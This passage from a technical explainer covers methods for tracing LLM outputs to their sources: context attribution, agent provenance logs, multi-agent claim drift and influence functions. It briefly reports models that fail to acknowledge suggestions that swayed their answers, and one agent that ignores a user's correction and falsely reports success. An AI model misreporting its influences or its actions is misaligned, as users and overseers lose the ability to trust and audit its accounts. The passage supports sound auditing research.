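Exact Shapley values require a result for every subset of the passages, which is impractical beyond a dozen or so. *ContextCite* (2024) instead fits a surrogate, a simple formula that predicts how the model would respond to deletions. It generates an answer, deletes random subsets of the sources, and computes the probability $p$ of the original answer after each deletion. It then looks for weights $w_i$ that make this approximation as close as possible:

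$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1v_1 + \cdots + w_nv_n.$$

Each $v_i$ is 1 if source $i$ was kept and 0 if it was deleted, $b$ is a constant, and the weights serve as the scores. The left side, called the logit, has no upper or lower limit, unlike a probability, so adding up several effects can't produce an impossible value. *ContextCite* uses a sparse fit, which sets most of the weights to zero. This suits a long prompt in which most sentences are irrelevant to a given statement.

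Random deletions often remove A and B together, so the fit can detect influence that leave-one-out misses. In the example, an ordinary least-squares fit to the 0/1 results for all 16 subsets gives C a weight of 3/4, A and B 1/4 each, and D 0, with a constant of −1/4. But a sum cannot express "A or B". With A removed, the formula predicts 0.75 when the true result is 1, and with C alone it predicts 0.5 when the true result is 0. A tracer should check a surrogate's predictions on deletions not used to fit it.

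The deletions still have to be repeated for every new answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid this by using attention weights, which the model computes anyway. Each layer of the model contains many small components called attention heads. Whenever the model generates a token, each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it. Simply averaging these weights across heads gives unreliable scores because the heads do different jobs. For example, when a model answers a question about the shortest field goal in a football game, one head attends to the three field-goal distances that the answer mentions, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the game report.

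AT2 learns a coefficient for each attention head by predicting the effects of random deletions on a set of training examples. For a new answer, it scores a passage by multiplying each head's attention to the passage by that head's coefficient and adding the results, with no further deletions. The scores were about as reliable as those from methods that repeat the deletions for every answer, and took several times less computation. Calculating them requires access to the model's internals. Because the scores are predictions of what a deletion would do, a tracer can confirm the most important ones by deleting the passages.

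Similarity to the question or answer is a much worse substitute. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, compared similarity scores with leave-one-out scores for a fixed answer. When the irrelevant passages came from unrelated questions, similarity separated useful from useless passages almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced these with passages retrieved for the same question that did not contain an answer. Keyword and embedding similarity dropped to chance, while the AUC of the leave-one-out scores fell by only 0.01. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that software can compare texts.)

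They also found that a passage's measured influence shrinks as prompts get longer, with an elasticity of −0.68. At that rate, doubling the number of passages reduces it by about 38%, so a threshold chosen for prompts with five passages may miss influential ones in prompts with fifty.

A method called "context attribution" may not measure influence. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski et al., 2025) uses the term for finding the sentences that support an answer. A one-billion-parameter model trained for this task outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model without that training on three of four datasets, and it helped people check answers faster and more accurately. The method never reruns the model that wrote the answer, so its results are evidence of which sentences support the answer, not which ones influenced it.

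### BLIP's search for a passage that is enough

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, look instead for a small part of the text that is enough to get the same answer. This is useful to reporters building a database of police use of force, who need to check the officers' names that a model extracts from more than 3,500 case files. The paper's method, BLIP, treats the model as a black box and needs neither weights nor probabilities.

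They call a selection of sentences a verifiable provenance if the same model, given only those sentences and the question, returns the same or an equivalent answer. A second language model can judge whether two answers are equivalent, and did so with about 94% accuracy in their tests. A provenance is minimal if deleting any one sentence changes the answer, and strictly minimal if no smaller selection of its sentences gives the same or an equivalent answer. This kind of provenance shows which sentences would have been enough to produce the answer, while a log records what happened.

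The simpler alternatives often fail this test. Given only the 10% of a text most similar to the question, GPT-4o reproduced its original answer in 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset. When three models were asked to list the sentences behind their answers, GPT-4o's list was enough to reproduce the answer 74% of the time, averaged over five datasets, compared with 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. These are old models, so current ones may do better. A failure also doesn't prove that the model ignored the listed sentences, because they may make sense only with other text around them.

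How well a search by deletion works depends on whether a sufficient selection of sentences stays sufficient when others are added back. A task is **strongly monotonic** if adding sentences never makes a sufficient selection insufficient. It is **weakly monotonic** if every sufficient selection can be expanded to the full text one sentence at a time, in at least one order, and stay sufficient at every step.

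To test strong monotonicity, Lin and colleagues started from a minimal selection for each question and tried 100 random larger ones that contained it. The larger selections reproduced the answer 88% to 94% of the time on average, depending on the model, so adding text to a prompt usually leaves the answer intact but sometimes changes it. They report this figure as the share of strongly monotonic tasks, but it is an average over selections, and a task with even one failure is not strongly monotonic. For 97% to 99% of tasks, they found a chain of the kind weak monotonicity requires.

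They also state that in weakly monotonic tasks every minimal selection is strictly minimal. The definition doesn't guarantee this, because the chain can bypass the selection in question. Suppose a text has four sentences, and the only sufficient selections are {1}, {1, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and the full text. This task is weakly monotonic. A search that deletes one sentence at a time from the end would remove sentence 4 and then stop at {1, 2, 3}, although sentence 1 alone is enough. Strong monotonicity rules this out.

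BLIP's pruning phase divides the text into 20 blocks, ranks them by relevance to the question and answer, and adds them in that order until the model reproduces the answer. If the first eight or so blocks are not enough, it switches to a binary search for the number needed. The refinement phase then deletes sentences from the end of the remaining text. For longer selections, it tries deleting one sentence, then two, then four, and goes back to one whenever the answer changes. It repeats this process until removing any single sentence would change the answer. Working from the end leaves the beginning of the prompt unchanged, so the model can reuse its earlier computation for those tokens, which makes them two to four times cheaper.

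On five datasets, the recommended version cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question and took about 4 to 10 seconds. The selections contained 3% to 11% of the text. Deleting one sentence at a time from documents of about 9,000 tokens took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as asking the question. BLIP's selections always reproduce the answer by design, because it deletes text only if the remaining text still produces that answer.

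A more informative test used two sets of questions about tables, and the researchers knew the correct rows for each question. BLIP returned exactly those rows for at least 96% of the questions. In a small study, eight participants rated its selections 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity.

**A passage can be sufficient to produce an answer without being used.** The table shows how the methods differ on the recall example, where the output is scored 1 if the figure appears and 0 if it doesn't.

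| Method | C and at least one of A and B needed | Any one of A, B and C enough |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | C 1; A, B and D 0 | all 0 |
| Shapley value | C 2/3; A and B 1/6 each; D 0 | A, B and C 1/3 each; D 0 |
| Linear fit to all 16 subsets | C 3/4; A and B 1/4 each; D 0 | A, B and C 1/4 each; D 0 |
| Minimal sufficient sets | {A, C} and {B, C} | {A}, {B} and {C} |

The minimal sets are the same as the why-provenance of the corresponding query. If the documents are in alphabetical order and the search deletes them from the end, it returns {A, C} under the stricter instruction, or {B, C} if A and B swap places. The result depends on the order of the search, so it can't show which press item the model relied on when it had both. If the model had learned the figure in training, even an empty prompt could be sufficient, so it is worth asking the question without any documents before interpreting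 results from any of these methods.

A passage can be enough to reproduce an answer without supporting it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about the year a paper was published, where an entry in its reference list for another paper from the same year can reproduce the answer. Similarly, if a model averages the numbers 1 to 5, the number 3 alone gives the same result. BLIP can look for several minimal selections and let a person reject such coincidences. Searching for up to five raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of answering the question, and the search may still miss some.

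### Training a model to report its influences

All these tests take extra work after the model has answered. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, instead try to make the model's own report more accurate. They count a piece of information as influential if the model gives the answer it points to, but gives that answer in at most one of four reruns without the information. They count it as non-influential if the model didn't originally give that answer, or if at least three reruns still give it. They discard cases where exactly two reruns give it.

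In the first test, eleven frontier models answered questions to which a user had added a suggested answer. Nine acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answer. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on suggestions that changed the answer and on those that didn't, was between 0.50 and 0.66. Guessing scores 0.50.

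Their training method, CREDIT, keeps a model's reasoning and answer and replaces only the last line, which states what the answer relied on. The new line lists the information if the reruns showed that it influenced the answer, and reads "none" otherwise. After training on such examples, four open models scored between 0.85 and 0.90. Some cases are easy, because a model that repeats a wrong suggestion has usually been influenced by it. Among answers that all agreed with the suggestion, agreement can't be used to detect influence, but three of the models still scored 0.74 to 0.82. Training a model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning did not improve the score for its final answer, which remained at 0.50.

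The training carries over only partly to other kinds of information. It raised Qwen3-8B's score on longer passages that argued for a wrong answer from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Training the same model on user suggestions alone lowered its score on tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53. With two conflicting sources in the prompt, models trained with CREDIT scored 0.75 to 0.79, and the two Qwen3 models acknowledged another AI's answer in only 8% to 9% of the cases where it had influenced theirs.

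Because the training labels come from removing one piece at a time, they have the same weakness as leave-one-out. If A, B and C are each enough to produce the figure, none of them counts as influential, and a perfectly trained model would generate a report that it relied on none of them. Zhou and colleagues caution that "non-influential" means only that the answer did not change, and that the model may still have used the information internally. For high-stakes uses, they recommend such reports only alongside reruns with each piece removed.

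## Following a claim back through an agent's tools, summaries and messages

Deleting passages from a prompt explains only a single model call. An agent makes many calls, and the output of one usually becomes part of the prompt for the next, so a claim in the final answer can be several steps away from its source document. Tracing it back requires a record of the run and a way to decide which earlier text mattered at each step.

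Suppose the recall agent's run has six turns:

1. A user asks for a write-up of the recall and gives the product code.
2. The model requests a search for that code.
3. The search tool returns documents A to D.
4. The model writes a summary, which gives the number of units as 12,000.
5. The user asks for a short notice for shops.
6. The model writes the notice, which repeats the figure.

### What to log

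PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a common vocabulary for such records. *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with fixed content, such as a document. An activity, such as a search, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility for an activity, so the user and the AI system in the example are both agents in this sense.

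*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds specific types for prompts and language models, which PROV lacks. It treats prompts and responses as kinds of entity, model calls and tool runs as kinds of activity, and an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent. Each model call links to its prompt, its response and a description of the model, including settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies.

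In this vocabulary, the example run is a graph in which the trace goes backwards in time. The third model call generated the notice, using a prompt that contained the summary. The second model call generated the summary, using a prompt that contained the four documents. The search returned those documents for a product code that the first model call had taken from the user's message. Written as a path, this is:

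notice → third model call → summary → second model call → documents A to D → search → first model call → user's first message

Chat software normally sends the whole conversation with every call, so the prompt for the notice contained the four documents as well as the summary. The record therefore can't show whether the model took the figure 12,000 from the summary or directly from one of the documents.

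Souza and colleagues collect their record with a wrapper around each model call and a marker in the code of each tool. They demonstrated it on a planned workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In this workflow, a language model helps decide how to print each layer, based partly on its earlier decisions, so one wrong decision could affect every later layer. The graph lets an engineer trace a bad layer back to the prompts and sensor readings behind it. The demonstration doesn't measure how often such a search finds the real cause.

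Ordinary logs often lack the links needed to trace a claim back to its source. Zheng and Yang (2027), in *TrajectoryDB*, note that without session identifiers, software may have to infer from shared text which requests belong together. In their trace from a production system, consecutive requests in the same workflow could be hours or days apart. It is much easier to record each event as it happens, with its own identifier and that of the event that led to it.

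Long-running agents also compact their context, replacing earlier messages with summaries to save space. Zheng and Yang describe failures in which an agent breaks a rule because a summary left out the message containing it. To diagnose such a failure, a tracer needs the original messages, which may contain the source, and the exact prompt for each call, which shows whether the source was still available to the model. A useful log therefore contains the full prompt of every call (including the system prompt), the response, the model version and settings, the arguments and raw result of every tool call, and any memory entries the agent read or wrote.

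### Execution links and support links

Even a complete log contains only some of the links a tracer wants. In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues define nine types of link and sort them by the evidence needed to establish each.

| What the link means | Types | How a tracer gets it |
|---|---|---|
| A step used or produced something, or a new version replaced an old one | use, generate, update | Mostly from the log |
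| A step happened, or happened differently, because of something earlier | trigger, depend-on | Mostly by rerunning the step with the earlier item removed or changed |
| Content is a transformation of earlier content | derive | By comparing the texts, or from the agent's own report |
| Content justifies, conflicts with or overrules something else | support, contradict, invalidate | From a person's or a model's judgement |

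A claim can derive from a source that doesn't support it, as when the agent misreads the regulator's notice and writes 21,000.

More detailed logging can't establish whether a source influenced a claim or supports it, so Wang and colleagues recommend logging each step and spending the rest of an auditing budget on being able to rerun steps and on a careful procedure for judging support.

They also catalogue benchmarks, in 25 entries, and find that none tests the whole chain from evidence and tool results through memory and intermediate claims to the final answer and any repair. No system in their comparison table is described as having a tamper-evident log, which lets readers detect later changes. Both findings apply only to the 71 works in the survey, which the researchers reached by following citations from 15 starting works. No second person independently checked how the works were classified.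 The researchers warn that their tables may omit existing benchmarks or systems. A system may also have protections that its description doesn't mention.

The lack of tamper-evidence matters most when the auditor doesn't trust the operator, who usually holds the log and could edit it. A standard protection is to store a hash with each entry, which is a short fingerprint computed from that entry and the previous hash. Changing an entry would then change its hash and every later one. An operator who holds the only copy could still recompute the whole chain, so an outside party needs to keep the latest hash. Wang and colleagues suggest that protecting the graph's structure may be enough, since this would reveal deleted or reordered steps without exposing private documents. Such protection shows that nobody changed the record, but a support link in it can still be wrong.

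### Why a single pass stops at the summary

A tracer could try to explain the notice by scoring all the earlier turns at once for their influence on "12,000". If the model copied the figure from the summary, the summary gets most of the credit and the documents get little, even though the figure originally came from them. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) calls this failure provenance collapse. Deleting the documents while keeping the summary also understates the documents' influence.

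In one example, an airline's agent tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The agent had worked this out four turns earlier from two facts: the customer was cancelling for health reasons, and the booking record showed that they had insurance. But a single pass gives the highest score to the message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. A person checking that message couldn't tell whether the claim about the refund was true.

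### One turn at a time

Tokengeist applies the same scoring method repeatedly, working backwards. In the recall run it would proceed as follows:

1. Start with "12,000" in the notice. Split everything before the notice into sentences and score each sentence for its influence on the figure. Each turn gets the score of its highest-scoring sentence.
2. Select the three turns with the highest scores.
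3. If a selected turn is a user message or the system prompt, stop there, because its text came from outside the run.
4. If it is a tool result, go straight to the assistant turn that made the call. The model didn't write the tool result, so there is no attention from it to measure.
5. If it is an assistant turn, make its whole text the new target and return to step 1, using only the turns before it.
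6. When there are no turns left to explain, or the trace is eight links long, remove the weak links. From each turn, keep only links that score at least 85% as high as the strongest one.

If the trace works, it runs from the notice back through the summary, the search results and the search request to the user's first message. When two paths lead to the same turn, Tokengeist adds a link to the existing turn instead of listing it twice. The pruning rule is relative because attention scores are small and vary from turn to turn. If three links from the summary score 0.10, 0.09 and 0.05, Tokengeist keeps the first two and drops the third. This can remove a source that had a real but smaller influence.

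This graph links whole turns. Documents A to D are all in one tool result, so a link to that turn does not show whether the claim came from the company's statement or the blog post. A tracer can check by deleting documents from the prompt that produced the summary and rerunning that call. Step 5 can also mix the sources of different claims. If the summary gives the product's price as well as the number of units, Tokengeist looks for the sources of both, and the sources of the price can end up in the trace for the number of units.

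### How much the repeated search helps

To test the method, Tang and colleagues built MTCABench, which contains 3,970 target spans from 685 conversations with tool-using agents. For each span, a reference graph shows which earlier turns it depends on, in chains up to 17 links long. The conversations come from two existing benchmarks, ConFETTI and TauBench. Chains average 6.9 links in TauBench, which covers airline and retail customer service, and 3.6 in ConFETTI.

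The main result is that Tokengeist has higher source recall than a single pass, meaning that its traces reach a larger share of the turns at the ends of the reference chains. With attention averaged over the whole model as the scoring method, a single pass reached 11% to 38% of those turns, depending on the model and benchmark. Tokengeist reached 82% to 94%.

This doesn't mean that it found 82% to 94% of the documents behind the agents' claims, because every tool result in the reference graphs links back to its tool call, so a chain never ends at a tool result. In the recall run, a trace would get full credit for reaching the user's first message, which contains only the product code, and none for finding the search results, which contain the figure. An F1 score over every turn in the graph is a better guide. It combines recall with precision, the share of a trace's turns that belong there,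 and on TauBench it rose from 19–24% to 68–71%.

Picking wrong turns also doesn't lower source recall. When Tang and colleagues replaced attention with simple text similarity, the repeated search still reached 76.5% of the end turns on TauBench, but the F1 for individual links was only 14.7%, compared with an average of 52.5% for attention. Repeating the search does little to help a scoring method that picks the wrong turns at each step. When the scoring method was AttnTrace and the model was the small Phi-4-mini, repetition raised the F1 for links only from 8.7% to 9.2%.

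Part of the gain comes from the fixed rule in step 4, which needs no model. Adding only that rule to a single pass raised the average F1 for links on TauBench from 18.8% to 30.4%, and the full search raised it to 52.5%. Source recall on TauBench barely changed with the rule, from 15.4% to 16.2%, but rose to 86.9% with the full search. On ConFETTI, where chains are shorter, the rule accounted for more than half of the improvement in links.

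A single pass could also miss a source because it is far back in a long prompt. Tang and colleagues argue that this distance makes the problem worse but isn't the cause. Their figures for TauBench suggest that distance and the number of links between source and claim matter about equally. A single pass found 59% of sources that were one link away and within four turns of the claim. That fell to 21% for sources two or three links away within the same four turns, and to 19% for sources one link away but ten or more turns back. The repeated search helps with both problems because it replaces one long search with several shorter ones. It took about 1.2 seconds per claim on TauBench, three to four times as long as a single pass.

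### Who wrote the reference graphs, and who read the text

To build the reference graphs, GPT-5.4 chose the spans, and it and three other OpenAI models each drew a graph for every span. In most cases a majority vote decided which graph to keep. No person drew any of the graphs from scratch. The three later models shared the same instructions and agreed closely, with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 for the turns they included, but models from one developer may also make the same mistakes.

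Three of the researchers reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's graphs and accepted 95 as correct or nearly so, although all three initially gave the same verdict on only 64. The 100 graphs came from the first round, in which an automatic check found formal defects in 18.9% of graphs, such as a quotation missing from the cited turn. The released graphs have no such defects, but a graph can pass the check and still contain a wrong link. For 52 difficult spans, one researcher compared the four candidate graphs without knowing which model had produced each.

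The models drew the graphs by reading the conversations, not by removing turns and rerunning the agent. A high score on MTCABench therefore shows that a trace matches a careful reader's judgment of where content came from. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, it is not direct evidence of what changed the agent's output. Their experiment with ContextCite, which estimates influence by deleting text, is reassuring because the repeated search improved its results too. The average F1 for links rose from 38.1% to 65.8% on ConFETTI and from 17.1% to 48.6% on TauBench.

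The model that computes the scores may also differ from the one that wrote the text. GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's side of the TauBench conversations, but its weights aren't public, so the researchers measured attention in open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The method can therefore be used on agents built on closed models, but the attention shows how the open model connects the turns, and GPT-4.1 may have connected them differently.

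To test whether this matters, two of the open models rewrote the agents' turns and then traced their own text. The repeated search still did better. With Llama 3.1 8B on TauBench, its F1 for links was 58.7%, compared with 32.1% for a single pass. But the models reproduced only 44% to 51% of the original tool calls, and the test included only claims whose entire chain the model had regenerated. The remaining TauBench chains were short, averaging 3.4 to 3.7 links, so the test is weaker evidence about long chains.

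In the rewriting test, when the original system prompt was included, Llama's attention over the finished text ranked the earlier turns exactly as its attention during writing had, in all 36 turns examined. Without the system prompt, the same three turns ranked highest in at most 8.3% of cases on either benchmark. An investigator who has the conversation but not the system prompt could therefore get a very different trace.

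### Dropped, merged and invented content

A summary drops a source when it leaves out something only that source contained. If the regulator's notice describes the figure of 12,000 as provisional and the summary omits this, the shop notice will probably present the figure as final. A reader who traces the figure back to the search results might notice the word "provisional", but this isn't possible if the operator saved only the summary. Tokengeist scores everything that came earlier in the saved conversation, so after context compaction it could credit text that was no longer in the model's prompt. To avoid this, the tracer should rebuild the actual prompt for each call.

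A summary can also merge sources. If one document reports 9,000 units sold in shops and another reports 3,000 sold online, the agent may correctly write that 12,000 were sold. Searching the documents for 12,000 finds nothing, and neither document supports the total alone, so the tracer has to keep links to both and check the addition. Merging can also produce a false claim from parts that are each true and sourced, for example by combining the number of units from one recall with the date of another.

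Finally, a summary can contain a claim that came from none of the documents, such as that a faulty battery caused the recall. The log will still list all four documents as inputs to the call that produced the summary. The correct trace stops at the summary, but by default Tokengeist has no minimum score and always selects the highest-scoring earlier turns, so it can return a plausible trail for an invented claim. Someone still has to check whether the text at the end of the trail supports the claim.

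Tracing an agent's false claim can be useful even when no source supports it, because the trace can show what misled the agent. In one ConFETTI conversation, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrects this to the hotel only. The agent cancels the flight anyway and reports success. The correct trace for that report leads to the first instruction, which the agent followed, rather than the correction it ignored. Across such errors, Tokengeist found the misleading text with an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.16 for a single pass over attention scores.

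### Claims passed through five agents

When several agents pass a claim along, each one can alter it. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, started with claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that the available evidence neither supported nor refuted. Five agents worked in sequence, each receiving the previous agent's text and writing a "concise verified summary" for the next, with no new evidence. Some runs used one model for all five steps, while others used five different models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, always in the order Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite.

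In the second half of the experiment, each agent also received labels giving the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return the claim and labels in separate fields. A language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another then compared each output with the original claim. The table shows the results after the fifth agent.

| Output compared with the original claim | Same model, text only | Same model, labels | Five models, text only | Five models, labels |
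|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Same claim with details added | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Only part of the claim | 3.9% | 0.04% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Contradicts the claim | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Claim lost | 7.4% | 1.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% |
| Average share of statements without support in the claim or evidence | 31% | 2% | 59% | 3% |

Without labels, a tracer who has only the final text from the five-model chain often can't match it to the original claim. Saving the intermediate messages shows where the claim changed. The share of outputs that kept the original meaning fell most at the fourth step, from 79% to 42%. Mistral was always fourth, so the experiment can't show whether the model or its position caused the drop.

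The labels may not account for all of the improvement. Agents in the labelled runs had to fill in a field for the claim, while the others wrote free text, and a model that fills in a field may simply copy what it received. In the five-model chain with labels, the first three agents produced no measurable change in meaning, which is consistent with copying. Cao and Dou didn't test the separate fields without the labels, or each label alone, so the cause remains unclear.

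The labels also don't add support for a claim. An output with the "same meaning" at the end of the chain is still an unsupported claim, and the label helps only if someone reads it. Mistral returned the complete set of labels in only 64.6% of cases. Granite, the next agent, did so in 99.9%, but the researchers scored each agent only on whether it repeated the labels it had received, so these figures don't measure how often labels survived the whole chain.

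It is therefore safer for the software that passes the messages to attach the source identifiers and keep its own copy of them. If the summary goes to a second agent with the identifiers of documents A to D attached, that agent can't lose them by rewriting the text. The identifiers still apply only to the summary as a whole, so they don't show which document the figure of 12,000 came from.

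## Estimating which training examples shaped an output

Once the developers have trained the student on the 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, the figure of 12,000 is in its weights, so a tracer has no passage to delete from the prompt. The equivalent test is to leave a pair out of the training data, train the student again and compare the answers. This might be feasible with 1,000 pairs and a small student, but it isn't with the billions of documents in a pretraining corpus. An influence function uses the existing model to estimate the result of retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

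### Deriving the formula

Suppose there are $n$ training examples, and training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)$. We want to know how removing one example $z$ would change the loss on a query $q$. In the recall case, $z$ is one of the pairs and $q$ is the user's question together with the answer 12,000. The derivation starts with a much smaller change than removal:

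1. Give $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best weights, $\theta_\epsilon$, are now those that minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)$.
2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon$ to 0. The result is $H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0$, so the optimum moves at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.
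4. Multiply by the query's gradient to find how fast the loss on $q$ changes: $-\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.
5. Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$.

The predicted change in the loss on $q$ when $z$ is removed is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

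A positive value means that removing $z$ would raise the loss, so $z$ made the answer more likely. Koh and Liang report the derivative in step 4, which has the opposite sign, so their helpful examples have negative scores. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out the minus sign. Confusing the two conventions reverses the ranking. One way to check is to score the query as if it were a training example. Extra training on a text should make that text more likely, so whichever sign this score has means "helpful". An example can be helpful in this sense even if the answer is false.

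### A case small enough to check

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The model is a single weight $\theta$, and its loss on a number $x$ is $\frac12(x-\theta)^2$. The value of $\theta$ with the lowest average loss is the mean, 4. The gradient for $x$ is $\theta - x$, which at $\theta = 4$ is −6 for the number 10. The second derivative is 1, so $H = 1$. By step 3, the mean moves by 6 for each unit of extra weight on the number 10. Removing the 10 means setting $\epsilon$ to −1/4, so the formula predicts a change of −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the real change is −2.

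The prediction is too small because it follows a straight line where the true path is curved. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on the number 10, the exact mean is $(4+10\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$, whose slope is 6 at $\epsilon = 0$ but about 10.7 at $\epsilon = -1/4$. Equivalently, $H$ is computed from all four numbers, including the 10, when only three will remain. Those three have a curvature of 3/4, and dividing −1.5 by 3/4 gives exactly −2, the true change. For the mean of $n$ numbers, the prediction is always $(n-1)/n$ of the true change, so with 1,000 numbers it would be off by only 0.1%.

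Estimating the change in the query's loss from the change in the weights adds another error. Suppose the query is the number 5, on which the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is −1. The formula predicts that removing 10 will raise this loss by ¼ × (−1) × (−6), or 1.5, but it actually rises by 4. It predicts that removing 1 will change the loss by −0.75, which would make the loss negative, but the true change is −0.5. Both predictions still have the right sign, because the 10 helps the model predict 5 and the 1 makes it worse. Tracers mostly use influence scores to rank examples, not to predict how much the loss will change.

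### What each factor contributes

The training gradient measures how strongly training on $z$ would change the weights. An example that the model already predicts well has a small gradient and usually a low score, even if the model learned a fact from it early in training. The query gradient shows which changes to the weights would affect the answer, and an example that would change the weights in an unrelated direction has little influence on the answer.

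The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring how much the other examples resist the removal of $z$. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the same pull moves the weights 10,000 times as far in the second. In their simple model that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens, leaving out the inverse Hessian makes every training image of a seven appear helpful for a test image of a seven, and every image of a one appear harmful. Including it shows that many sevens are harmful, because they look so different from the test image that they lower the model's confidence that it is a seven.

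A similar effect occurs in language models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "shrimp" in a sentence about a stingray that feeds on caridean shrimp. They scored each token of a training paragraph that states this fact. When they compared gradients without curvature, the highest-scoring tokens included part of "hunts" and two occurrences of "of", and "shrimp" came sixth. With curvature, the scores concentrated on "of caridean", the words just before "shrimp".

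### Making the formula affordable

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by multiplying the Hessian for one example by a vector, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Repeated multiplications approach $H^{-1}\nabla L(q)$. This only has to be done once per query, and then each training example's score is a single dot product. However, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, note that LiSSA, a common version of this method, often needs thousands of iterations.

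**Gradient similarity** replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, which leaves only the dot product of the two gradients. This option takes the least compute, but it ignores the curvature information in the inverse Hessian.

**Random projection** shortens each gradient by multiplying it by the same random matrix, so that every entry of the result is a random weighted sum of the original entries. Dot products between the shortened gradients are approximately the same as between the full ones, and the approximation improves as the shortened gradients get longer. TRAK, a method from 2023, applies one such matrix to the whole gradient. Using the structure of a layer often takes less computation. For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two much shorter vectors, the layer's input and the gradient at its output, and software can shorten each separately. A layer with 8,192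 inputs and 8,192 outputs has about 67 million weights. Shortening both vectors to 64 entries reduces the layer's gradient to 4,096 entries.

TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues developed for their search of a 160-billion-token corpus, combines projection with a rough curvature correction. It estimates the curvature from the projected gradients of the training examples and queries, which takes one pass over the training data. It also scales every gradient to the same length so that a few examples with very large gradients don't dominate the results. The score therefore measures similarity on a scale from −1 to 1 and no longer estimates how much the loss would change.

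**Kronecker-factored curvature** keeps the gradients at full length and simplifies the Hessian instead. The most common version, EK-FAC, works as follows:

1. Treat each layer separately, ignoring any curvature that involves two layers at once.
2. Run the model over training text and record how the layer's inputs vary together, in a matrix $A$, and how the gradients at its outputs vary together, in a matrix $S$.
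3. Approximate the layer's curvature by the Kronecker product of $A$ and $S$, which contains every entry of $A$ multiplied by every entry of $S$. This would be accurate if the inputs and the output gradients were independent.
4. Find the main directions of variation in $A$ and $S$, run the model over the text again, and measure how much the gradients really vary along each combination of directions.
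5. To apply the inverse, express the query's gradient in these directions and divide each component by the measured variation plus a small constant.

For the layer above, $A$ and $S$ each have about 67 million entries, while the layer's full curvature matrix has $4.5 \times 10^{15}$. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to apply this method to large language models.

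Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, timed the alternatives on a tiny model with about 1.6 million analysed weights. Conjugate gradients, another method that works by repeated multiplication, took 15 minutes to score 500 training examples for one query. EK-FAC took 70 minutes to prepare and then under four seconds per query, so it was faster overall from the fifth query on. For a square layer, the matrices EK-FAC stores take up three times as much space as the layer's weights, and the ratio is higher for other shapes.

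### Following the training run

All of these methods use only the final weights. Trajectory methods use the training run itself, so they can account for the order of the training data. In the simplest form of training, a step on example $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and lowers the loss on the query $q$ by about $\eta\,\nabla L(q)^\top\nabla L(z)$. TracIn, from 2020, sums these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. It requires about as much compute as gradient similarity, multiplied by the number of checkpoints.

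TracIn leaves out what happens to the change afterwards. If the model saw $z$ at step $s$ and training ended at step $T$, the effect of skipping $z$ at that step is approximately

$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top \Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_s),$$

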